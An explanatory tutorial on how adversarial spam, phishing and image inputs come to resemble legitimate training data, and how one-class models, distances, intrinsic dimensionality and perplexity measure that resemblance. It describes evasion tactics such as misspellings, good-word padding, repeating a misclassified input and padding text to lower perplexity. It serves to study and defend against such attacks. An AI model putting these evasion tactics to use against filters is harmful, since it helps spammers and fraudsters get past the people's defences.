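# How adversarial inputs come to resemble legitimate training data, and how the resemblance is measured

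## What does it mean for an adversarial input to resemble training data?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. In machine learning, a training algorithm derives the sorting rules from examples, which people have usually labelled beforehand, and the developer then applies the finished model to new inputs. This makes sense only if the new inputs are related to the examples. The usual assumption is that both come from the same source, which produces some inputs often, some rarely and nearly all conceivable ones practically never. For a company's spam filter, the source of legitimate examples would be the ordinary mail that its staff receive, past and future. That source is the training distribution, and the legitimate examples in the training set are a limited sample from it.

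The assumption that a model's inputs come from the same distribution as its training data fails when someone wants the model to be wrong. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) describes how an attacker who supplies the inputs can draw them from a different distribution. An adversarial input is one that someone has made or altered on purpose so that a model errs. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained, and the attacker works only through the inputs it receives. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing.

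The same spam message can evade a filter and later poison its training data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers misspell the words that give spam away and add words typical of legitimate mail. This is evasion when the filter is already in use. It becomes poisoning if the user then trains the filter on those messages. According to the review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), the filter can learn to treat the harmless words as evidence of spam, which makes it less effective.

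Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model and, in the strictest version, the training data too. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its training data. Resemblance is puzzling in the black-box case because the attacker has never seen the training data, yet sends inputs that look like it. The resemblance could come from luck, general knowledge of what such data look like, or information gained from the model's answers.

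### Close to what?

An adversarial input can resemble training data in three senses. It may be close to its source example, the input the attacker started from. It may be probable under the training distribution. Or it may be close to a particular example in the training set.

Each input can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per feature. A feature is any property that the model takes in as a number, such as how often the word "invoice" occurs or the brightness of one pixel. Legitimate examples cluster in some parts of this space and are sparse or absent in others. Density is how concentrated the training distribution's probability is around a given point. Researchers have only a sample from that distribution, so they have to estimate density, and the estimate depends on the method they use.

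Natural data occupy only a tiny part of a high-dimensional input space. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and setting every pixel at random almost always produces static. Images of handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the shape of loops. Researchers therefore often assume that natural data lie in or near a thin, lower-dimensional region of the input space, called the data manifold, much like a sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. An input can be very close to the manifold without lying on it, like a point one millimetre above the paper.

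An adversarial input can be very close to the image it was made from and still be very unlikely to appear in the training data. Common image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If you add 0.3 to every pixel of a photograph, people won't notice the change, but a pixel with a brightness of 87 now has a brightness of 87.3, which no such file contains.

The company's spam filter illustrates how the three claims differ. Suppose a spammer takes last week's advertisement for pills, which the filter caught, and changes "pharmacy" to "ph4rmacy". The new message is almost identical to its source, but it is improbable as legitimate mail, since the staff's correspondents do not write like that, and no legitimate training record is close to it.

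A fraudster writes a message from scratch, with two polite lines, an attached invoice, and a request to confirm by Friday. There is no source message that it could be close to, but it is highly probable because office mail contains many similar notes. It doesn't have to be closer to any particular record than a new, legitimate invoice would be.

An adversarial input can be close to a training record without resembling the input it was made from or typical legitimate data, if the record itself is unusual. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes the public SpamAssassin collection, which sets apart 250 of its 4,150 legitimate emails as "hard ham", honest messages with coloured text, odd markup and other features that usually mark spam. Suppose the company's archive holds one such message, a garish flyer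 for a summer party. A spammer reworks a plain casino advertisement through dozens of trial submissions until one version gets in, and that version happens to have nearly the flyer's wording and layout. It is very different from the original advertisement, and hardly any legitimate mail looks like it.

All three can also occur together, as when an attacker steals a routine invoice from a mailbox that was included in the training set and changes only the account number.

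Image research made these distinctions easy to miss. The attacker normally starts from a genuine photograph that the classifier handles correctly. That photograph already comes from the training distribution, so staying close to it looks like staying close to the distribution. Goodfellow writes that the attacker's distribution in most such work remains similar to the training distribution, in the sense that each attack input is a slightly modified draw from it. But this describes closeness to a source example, and the pixel example shows that a small change to every draw can produce a distribution that a simple test tells apart from the original. In spam filtering, the source example is usually spam, so researchers are unlikely to mistake closeness to it for resemblance to legitimate messages.

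Definitions of adversarial examples differ on whether the input must resemble an original. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as similar to an original input, for instance by some measure of distance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use a broader definition that includes any input an attacker intentionally designed to cause a mistake. They then distinguish attackers who must start from a given example from attackers who may submit anything that looks real to a person. They note that earlier work on spam made much the same distinction between spammers who need one particular message to get through and spammers who are content with any. The broader definition is better suited to studying resemblance because it doesn't restrict how the input was made.

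An adversarial input can also be an unaltered example. In the "test set attack", which Goodfellow adopts from Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary examples until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that one repeatedly. With an error rate of 2 percent, the search takes 50 tries on average. Every input is drawn from the training distribution, so no test of a single input could find anything odd about it. Only the stream of inputs is odd, because ordinary traffic does not repeat one input several thousand times.

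Some attackers deliberately make their inputs resemble training data. The overview *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* mentions similarity to training examples as an extra constraint that can make an attack harder to detect. But unwanted inputs can also resemble legitimate ones without deliberate effort. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had two language models sort 23,100 emails, most of them machine-written variants of real messages, into phishing, spam and valid mail. From subject and body alone, Qwen-2.5-72B recognised about 25 percent of the spam and Gemini-3.1-Pro about 29 percent, and both labelled most of the rest as valid, although nobody had tuned the messages against either model. Spam and valid mail are already hard to separate because a good deal of marketing now counts as legitimate mail. So when a harmful or unwanted input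 looks legitimate, that alone is weak evidence of a skilled attacker.

Different measurements capture different kinds of closeness. Eskandarian and colleagues compared legitimate emails with older phishing messages and with phishing messages written by language models. They turned each email into a list of word weights, in which rarer words count for more, and computed how closely the lists point in the same direction. The machine-written messages were closer to legitimate mail than the older ones were. This result is an average over many pairs of emails, so it reflects likeness to legitimate mail in general and hardly reflects closeness to any one email. It also doesn't measure density, because a message that shares a few words with every legitimate email can have a high average score without being much like any of them.

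### Two features, four inputs

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which each input has two binary features, X1 and X2. The training data consist of one legitimate input, (1,1), and one malicious input, (0,0). For illustration, X1 could be 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book, and X2 could be 1 if the message replies to an earlier one.

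No training example covers the mixed cases, (1,0) and (0,1), so the defender has to decide how to classify them. The classifier in the example accepts an input if X1 or X2 is 1. This is sensible for a mail filter because it accepts mail from a friend who raises a new subject and from a stranger who answers a question.

| Input | Classifier's answer | Features changed from the malicious example | New rule that rejects it but keeps (1,1) |
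|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Reject | 0 | Not needed |
| (1,0) | Accept | 1 | Accept only if X2 = 1 |
| (0,1) | Accept | 1 | Accept only if X1 = 1 |
| (1,1) | Accept | 2 | None exists |

Three of the four inputs get through, and an attacker who only wants to evade the filter has no reason to prefer one over another. For the defender, they are very different. If the attack arrives as (1,0), the defender can retrain the classifier to accept an input only if X2 is 1, which blocks the attack and still admits the legitimate example. This stricter rule also rejects a legitimate message from a friend with a new subject, but the filter still works. If the attack arrives as (0,1), the defender can instead require X1 to be 1.

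Retraining on X1 and X2 can't separate the attack at (1,1) from the legitimate example with the same values. Any rule that uses only those two features gives both the same answer, so a rule that rejects the attack must also reject the legitimate example. The defender needs a new feature, perhaps where the links in the message lead, and new training data that includes it. Both take time and money. The defender can no longer use the existing training data, a situation Sethi and colleagues call data nullification, citing *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) for the term.

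An attacker who picks at random among the three accepted inputs chooses (1,1) one time in three, so the defender can recover two times in three. Sethi and colleagues call the defender's protection here adversarial uncertainty, meaning that the attacker lacks the training data and does not know how much each feature matters. This protection is fragile because an attacker who notices that either feature alone is enough for acceptance can set both, producing (1,1) every time without having seen any training data.

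The attack at (1,1) is as far from the attacker's starting point, (0,0), as this space allows, while (1,0) and (0,1) are each one step away. Getting closer to the legitimate data here means moving further from the starting point, whereas with altered photographs, closeness to the source and closeness to legitimate data seem to go together. The example cannot separate probability from closeness to a record, though, because its legitimate distribution consists of a single record. The attack also copies that record in only two features. A fraudulent reply from a hijacked account and an honest reply from a colleague can both be (1,1) without having a sentence in common. Resemblance always depends on which features somebody chose to record, so adding a new feature can undo it.

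In real data, attack inputs overlap with legitimate examples to varying degrees, and the more they overlap, the worse any retrained classifier will separate the two. Attacks on spam filters cover much of this range. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) includes attacks that insert a single legitimate sentence into a spam email and others that use whole emails written by the language model GPT-3.5. Cruder padding changes some features but not others, which puts it nearer to (1,0) than to (1,1). Retraining should therefore help against it, and *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* describes a consistent result from Lowd and Meek in 2005: appended "good words" easily fooled a simple statistical filter, but frequent retraining could make the attack less effective.

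A resemblance score measures how closely a set of attack inputs matches legitimate data. For example, it can be the share of inputs that pass a one-class model, which is fitted to legitimate examples alone. Researchers use such scores to infer what the attacker knows, reasoning that inputs like (1,1), with every feature right, are hard to produce by chance. Defenders use them to detect attacks and poisoned training examples by flagging whatever looks improbable, but in data nullification they find nothing to flag. A third use is to judge whether private training data has leaked, which is closely related to membership inference (deciding whether a particular record was in the training set). Privacy risk depends on closeness to particular records, however, and the fraudster's invoice would get a high score for probability even if no record had leaked.

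## How does a one-class model score closeness to legitimate data?

A one-class model gives each input a score that is high near the legitimate examples and low far from them, and accepts the input if the score is above a threshold. The most direct way to get such a score is to estimate the density of the training distribution, and several widely used one-class models are closely related to density estimation.

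### Estimating density with kernels

Suppose a mail filter records one feature of each message, scaled from 0 to 1, and five legitimate messages have the values 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80. To estimate the density of legitimate messages at another value, you could count those in a fixed-width window centered on it, then divide by the total number of legitimate messages and the window's width. But as the window moves, the estimate jumps whenever a message enters or leaves it, and a message near the edge counts as much as one in the middle.

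Kernel density estimation replaces the window with a weight that fades smoothly with distance. Statisticians call this weight a kernel, and the usual choice is the Gaussian:

$$k(x_i, x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example, $x$ is the input to be scored, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The bandwidth $h$ controls how fast the weight fades. The kernel is 1 when the two points coincide, 0.61 when they are one bandwidth apart and 0.01 at three bandwidths. The density estimate adds up the kernel values for all $n$ examples and divides by a constant:

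$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x_i, x)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The factor $(2\pi)^{d/2}h^d$ makes the total probability equal 1. It is the same for every $x$, so it has no effect on which inputs rank above which. Without it, what remains is the average kernel value, which lies between 0 and 1 and is easier to read.

Now two attack messages arrive, with the values 0.76 and 0.55. The first falls among the legitimate values and the second well below them.

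| Bandwidth | Average kernel value at 0.76 | Average kernel value at 0.55 | Lowest value among the legitimate examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.92 | 0.992 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the attack at 0.55 fails at the narrow bandwidth but passes easily at the wide one, although only the bandwidth, which the analyst chose, has changed. Setting the cut-off from the scores of the legitimate examples, as in the last column, partly fixes this. The attack then fails at the wide bandwidth too, because its score of 0.92 is below the new cut-off of 0.992.

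Widening the kernel stops working when the legitimate data form separate clusters. Suppose the feature is message length, and the legitimate messages are short replies at 0.20 and 0.25 and long newsletters at 0.75 and 0.80. An attack of medium length, at 0.50, resembles neither group. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the attack scores about two millionths, while each legitimate message scores 0.40. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the attack scores 0.86, while the legitimate messages score only 0.76 to 0.79. The wide kernel merges the two clusters into a single peak in the empty space between them, so any cut-off that accepts the legitimate messages also accepts the attack.

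### The one-class support vector machine

A filter only has to determine whether an input lies in the region that holds most legitimate data, so it doesn't need a density estimate, which ranks every possible input. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) presented an algorithm that looks for this region directly, now known as the one-class support vector machine. The algorithm follows the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle of never solving a more general problem than the one you have. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes one-class methods as looking for a single level set, meaning the points whose density exceeds one chosen level, whereas a density estimate gives all the level sets.

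The algorithm treats each example $x_i$ as a point $\Phi(x_i)$ in a new space, usually with very many dimensions, where the dot product of two points equals their kernel value. Nobody has to compute these points, because the algorithm only uses their dot products. With the Gaussian kernel, every mapped point is at distance 1 from the origin, since $k(x,x)=1$. Any two of them are also less than a right angle apart, since the kernel is always positive. A flat boundary can therefore separate all of them from the origin. The algorithm pushes this boundary as far from the origin as it can while keeping most of the examples beyond it:

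$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho} \;\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The vector $w$ gives the boundary's direction, and the boundary lies at a distance of $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$ from the origin. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ falls short of the boundary. The parameter $\nu$ (nu), between 0 and 1, controls the penalty on slack. When $\nu$ is small, the penalty is large and the boundary has to include nearly all the examples.

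To solve the problem, one attaches a multiplier $\alpha_i$ to each example's constraint and sets the derivatives to zero. This gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i)$ and leaves a simpler problem in the multipliers alone:

$$\min_{\alpha} \;\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The model then accepts an input $x$ if

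$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) - \rho \ge 0$$

The score is a weighted average of the kernel values between the input and the training examples, minus a threshold. Training gives more weight to examples that have low kernel values with the rest, so the weight collects at the edges of the data, and interior examples often get none. The examples with nonzero weight are called support vectors.

The cap on the weights explains the two roles of $\nu$. No weight can exceed $1/(\nu n)$ and the weights sum to 1, so at least $\nu n$ examples must have nonzero weight, which makes them support vectors. Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most $\nu n$ examples can be outside. With 100 training messages and $\nu = 0.1$, at most ten are outside and at least ten are support vectors. In one two-dimensional test with $\nu = 0.5$, Schölkopf and colleagues found that 43 percent of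 the examples were outside and 54 percent were support vectors. They also proved that, under mild conditions, both fractions approach $\nu$ as the sample grows.

At $\nu = 1$ the cap is $1/n$, so the weights can sum to 1 only if each equals $1/n$. The weighted sum is then the average kernel value from the table, and the model is a density estimate with a threshold. The fitted threshold is useless here because every training example lies on or outside the boundary, so the analyst has to choose another. At lower values of $\nu$ the model no longer estimates density everywhere, and its boundary encloses a region that holds at least a fraction $1-\nu$ of the training examples. An analyst who wants a region with at least 95 percent of the probability can therefore try $\nu = 0.05$, an approach that *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) describes.

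The user must choose the kernel width, and Schölkopf and colleagues left open how to do so. In the same two-dimensional tests, a few stray points in one corner had almost no effect on a model with $\nu = 0.5$. Lowering $\nu$ to 0.1 made the points affect the model, and so did narrowing the kernel with $\nu$ kept at 0.5.

### Spheres, and features learned from the data

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data in a sphere. The method looks for the centre $c$ and radius $R$ of the smallest sphere that holds the examples, again with slack for a few that stay outside. An example's slack is now its squared distance from the centre minus $R^2$, or zero if the example is inside the sphere. The method picks $c$ and $R$ to minimise

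$$\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\max\left(0,\; \lVert x_i - c\rVert^2 - R^2\right) + R^2$$

For the five values of the first example, with no slack, the centre is 0.75 and the radius is 0.05. The attack at 0.76 is inside the region, and the attack at 0.55 is four radii from the centre. There is no bandwidth to choose, but the region has to be round. For the short replies and long newsletters, the centre is 0.50, so the medium-length attack would get the best possible score.

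To obtain other shapes, one can fit the sphere to the mapped points $\Phi(x_i)$. With the Gaussian kernel this gives the same model as the one-class support vector machine. The squared distance from a mapped input to the centre is

$$\lVert \Phi(x) - c\rVert^2 = k(x,x) - 2\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) + \text{constant}$$

and since $k(x,x)$ is always 1, this distance shrinks exactly as the weighted sum of kernel values grows. The two methods coincide for any kernel with a constant $k(x,x)$. They differ for a plain dot product, where one draws a flat boundary through the original feature space and the other a sphere.

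Both methods work with the features they get. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to produce new features in which the legitimate examples lie close together. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it, the analyst first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then reconstructs it. The average compressed example becomes the centre $c$. The analyst then discards the reconstructing half and trains the compressing half, $\phi$, to minimise

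$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i;W) - c\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W^l\rVert_F^2$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights, $W^l$ for those in layer $l$, and the second term discourages large weights. The score of a new input is its squared distance from $c$, so a low score means close. This objective contains no radius, and the analyst has to add a threshold afterwards. It also has a degenerate solution to guard against: a network that sent every input to $c$ would make the first term zero and give the worst attack a perfect score.

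### The data-leak score

Sethi and colleagues fit a one-class support vector machine to the legitimate training examples, with $\nu = 0.1$ and a Gaussian (radial) kernel. Their data-leak score, a metric they call ad hoc, is the fraction of attack inputs that this model accepts. A high score is supposed to indicate that the attacker can closely mimic legitimate data.

They give the kernel's width as $\gamma = 0.1$. This refers to another way of writing the Gaussian kernel, which also appears in *Malicious Overtones* (2019), a study of one-class models for detecting data theft:

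$$k(x_i,x) = \exp(-\gamma\,\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2h^2}$$

A small $\gamma$ therefore means a wide kernel. Sethi and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so with two features all the data lie in the unit square. The most distant points are opposite corners, with a squared distance of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ and a kernel value of $\exp(-0.2)$, or about 0.82. Even two inputs that differ as much as possible therefore count as 82 percent similar. The corresponding bandwidth, about 2.24, is larger than the square's diagonal, about 1.41.

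A kernel this smooth does not make the model accept everything, because the fitted threshold rises along with the scores. It does restrict the shape of the region. For small exponents, $\exp(-u)$ is close to $1-u$, so the weighted sum of kernel values is roughly

$$1 - \gamma\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2$$

The sum in this expression equals the squared distance from $x$ to the weighted mean of the examples, plus a constant. Inputs with the same score therefore lie on a circle around that mean, and the model is equivalent to the plain enclosing sphere. This suits the artificial data in the experiments. Sethi and colleagues drew every legitimate feature from a bell curve centred at 0.75, which produces a single round cluster. Real data can be elongated, curved or split into clusters, and a circle around such data also encloses empty space. An attack input in that space would raise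 the data-leak score without resembling any legitimate example.

The effect of the setting also depends on the number of features. The CAPTCHA data from the same study, which records mouse movements of people and bots, has 26 features, so opposite corners have a kernel value of $\exp(-2.6)$, or about 0.07.

The data-leak score can also duplicate the effective attack rate, which is the share of attacks that the defender accepts. In their two-dimensional illustration, Sethi and colleagues use a one-class model with the same settings as the defender's classifier. If the two models also share their training data, they are identical, and the one-class model accepts every attack that evades the defender. The published values of the two measures differ, so their computations must have differed somewhere.

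### Why many features cause trouble

The sample size needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. If each feature's range is divided into ten intervals, one feature gives ten cells to fill with examples, two give a hundred, and ten give ten billion, nearly all of which would be empty in any real dataset.

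A bandwidth that works for one feature also fails for many. Suppose every feature of the legitimate data varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the kernel has a bandwidth of 0.05. At the average squared distance between two legitimate examples, the kernel value is 0.37 with one feature and about 0.00005 with ten. With ten features, every legitimate message seems isolated, and a new one scores almost as badly as an attack. A wider kernel raises the scores, but a very wide one makes the boundary a sphere again. Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. In data of this kind, the squared distance between two examples typically varies by 100 percent of its average with two features, but by only 5 percent with 784, the number of pixels in a small digit image.

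Sethi and colleagues write that the data-leak score is hard to compute for high-dimensional data because an accurate one-class model is hard to train, and they left three of their datasets out of that experiment. The number of features cannot fully explain the difficulty, because the two digit datasets they left out have 16 features and the CAPTCHA data they kept have 26. The one-class models had low training accuracy on the omitted datasets. If those models also used $\nu = 0.1$, they rejected at most about a tenth of the legitimate training examples, so most of the errors must have been malicious examples that fell inside the region. A nearly spherical region could well produce that result.

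The usual response is to reduce the number of features before drawing the boundary. Some methods learn a projection to fewer dimensions and an enclosing sphere at the same time. Others take features from a neural network trained for another purpose and pass them to a one-class support vector machine. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) contrasts these hybrid methods with methods like Deep SVDD, which learn the features using the one-class objective.

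Learned features make the model easier to fit but give attackers something new to exploit. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to recognise drones, using features from image networks that they left unchanged. The classifier was not strictly one-class, because its training data also included birds and airliners. An attacker with full access who could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range brought the models close to chance, though the largest of the three networks held up better. Changes of about 1.6 percent of the range had only a mild effect. An attacker who targets the features directly can make an input that is close to the legitimate data in the network's feature space but looks nothing like it to a person.

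### Comparing attacks with held-out data

Suppose a one-class model accepts 60 percent of the attack inputs. That figure has to be compared with the acceptance rate for held-out data, the legitimate examples that the analyst set aside before fitting the model. If the model accepts 90 percent of the held-out data, the attacks are still noticeably less typical than real mail, but if it accepts only 60 percent, its decisions don't separate the two. The attacks can even have the higher rate, because an attacker can aim for the middle of the region the model accepts, while legitimate mail includes unusual messages. When Schölkopf and colleagues ran their algorithm on scanned handwritten digits, with no attacker involved, most of the 20 worst outliers were atypical or mislabelled digits.

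A model's acceptance rate on its training examples doesn't show how often it will accept new legitimate data. Setting $\nu = 0.1$ guarantees that the model accepts about 90 percent or more of the training examples, however badly it does on new data. With a very narrow kernel, for example, the accepted region shrinks to small areas around the training examples and excludes most new legitimate mail. Schölkopf and colleagues concluded from their error bounds that the threshold for new data should be somewhat lower than the fitted one. Sethi and colleagues' results table lists training accuracy beside the data-leak score, but no acceptance rate for held-out data.

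The analyst can set the threshold on one part of the held-out data, for instance so that the model rejects 5 percent of it, and report the acceptance rate on another part. Both rates need a margin of error. With 40 attack inputs, as in the two-dimensional illustration, an acceptance rate near one half is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger if the attacker produced the inputs by varying a few originals.

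A one-class model can accept most held-out legitimate data and still have an acceptance region that is far too large. In the earlier example of short replies and long newsletters, both bandwidths accept all four messages if each threshold is set at the lowest legitimate score. But the narrow kernel accepts only a tenth of the range from 0 to 1, in two separate pieces, while the wide one accepts everything from 0.20 to 0.80. Random inputs spread evenly over the range would reveal the difference, since the narrow kernel would accept about 10 percent of them and the wide one about 60 percent. Tax and Duin used such inputs in 2001 to choose the kernel width and the slack penalty together, according to *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010).

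Testing the model on random inputs is less useful when the data has hundreds of features, because those inputs look like noise and almost any model rejects them. In that case, a better comparison is malicious examples that nobody has altered to evade the filter. If the model accepts 55 percent of these unaltered examples and 60 percent of the attacks, the attacker's changes have made the attacks only slightly more like legitimate data.

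## Which other measures of resemblance are used, and why do they disagree?

A one-class model compares a single input with the legitimate data as a whole. Other measures compare the input with the example the attacker started from, or compare a set of attack inputs with a set of legitimate ones. These measures often disagree because an input can be close to its source but far from everything else, or the reverse. Even measures that compare the same things can disagree, because the result also depends on how the analyst represents the inputs.

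### Distance from the source example

Most research on altered images measures the size of the alteration. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the change is $\delta = x' - x$, and its size is a norm:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the norm adds up the changes to all the pixels, and with $p=2$, it is the straight-line distance. The related $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's task as finding an $x'$ that changes the classifier's answer while keeping the norm of $\delta$ below a limit $\epsilon$.

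The choice of norm can determine which of two changes to an image is larger. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1, while turning five black pixels white has an $L_\infty$ norm of 1, so the brightening is smaller. But the brightening is larger under the $L_2$ norm, at 2.8 compared with 2.2 for the five pixels.

Pixel norms can also be large when the picture looks the same. If you shift a chessboard of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white one black. The $L_2$ distance is then 28, the largest possible for an image of this size, but a person sees the same pattern.

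Perceptual distances try to fix this. A common one is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's activations at several layers:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, scaled to length one, and layer $l$ has $H_l \times W_l$ positions. The developers fitted the weights $w_l$, which multiply the activations one by one, to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. But LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial inputs fool, so a change that people cannot see may still shift the activations and raise the distance.

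None of these measures uses any legitimate example except the source. The "ph4rmacy" message would count as very close by them. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) makes this restriction explicit by treating distance from the source image as a probability distribution centred on that image, which is a Gaussian for the squared $L_2$ norm. The paper then replaces the single image with a set of pictures of the same thing, such as one particular corgi. A new picture of that dog in another pose now counts as close, however many pixels differ.

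### Distance from the legitimate data

The simplest measure that uses the training data is the distance from an input to its nearest training example, or to its $k$-th nearest. In the earlier example of five legitimate messages between 0.70 and 0.80, the attack at 0.76 is 0.01 from the nearest message, closer than any two of the five are to each other. The attack at 0.55 is 0.15 from the nearest message.

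With $k=1$, the measure shows how close an input is to a particular record, which density doesn't. With larger values of $k$, it shows something more like how close the input is to the legitimate data in general. For example, the casino advertisement that ended up with the wording of the garish party flyer is very close to its nearest record but far from its fifth nearest.

Ordinary distance also ignores how features vary together. Suppose a company's longer newsletters nearly always have more links. Length and number of links are each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A message at (1,1) is long and has many links, while one at (1,−1) is equally long but has few. Both are 1.41 from the mean, although the second combination hardly ever occurs.

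The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances of the features and the covariances between them:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This gives $(1 + 1 - 1.8)/0.19$, or about 1.05, for (1,1) and $(1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20$ for (1,−1). The data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal through (1,1) and only 0.1 across it, so a step of the same length adds much more to the distance when it crosses the diagonal. If the newsletters follow a Gaussian distribution, 59 percent of them are further out than (1,1), but only about one in 22,000 is further out than (1,−1). A one-class model with a nearly spherical region, like the one used for the data-leak score, would give the two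 messages about the same score.

For Gaussian data, the log density is $-D^2/2$ plus a constant, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, so ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by density. *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (2025) uses this link to generalise a standard test of fit in physics. For data in separate clusters, the two rankings differ because the mean can lie in a region with no data, as the centre of the enclosing sphere did for the short replies and long newsletters. A common remedy is to compute a mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest one.

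Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances to the nearest neighbours differently. It estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows as one looks further from the input. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block about eight times as many, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. With $r_i$ as the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours, a standard estimate is

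$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If a legitimate input has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID is about 1.7. An input that an attack has pushed away from the data might have neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, which gives an LID of about 8.5. Researchers have used such high values as a sign of tampering. But LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so it would be the same if all four neighbours were ten times further away.

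### Likelihood and perplexity

Many generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can also estimate the density of that data at any input. This estimate is the input's likelihood under the model. A flow model, for instance, learns an invertible function $f$ that turns training images into Gaussian noise, and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

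The first term is the log density of the resulting noise. The second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

For text, the usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

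If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well. Because the formula averages over tokens, an odd token raises the perplexity of a long text less than that of a short one. If one token has a probability of one in a million and the others stay at one quarter, a message of 10 tokens has a perplexity of 13.9, but one of 100 tokens has only 4.5. A spammer can therefore lower the perplexity of a message containing "ph4rmacy" by adding ordinary sentences. Perplexity also measures resemblance to the text the language model was trained on, which is usually not the company's mail.

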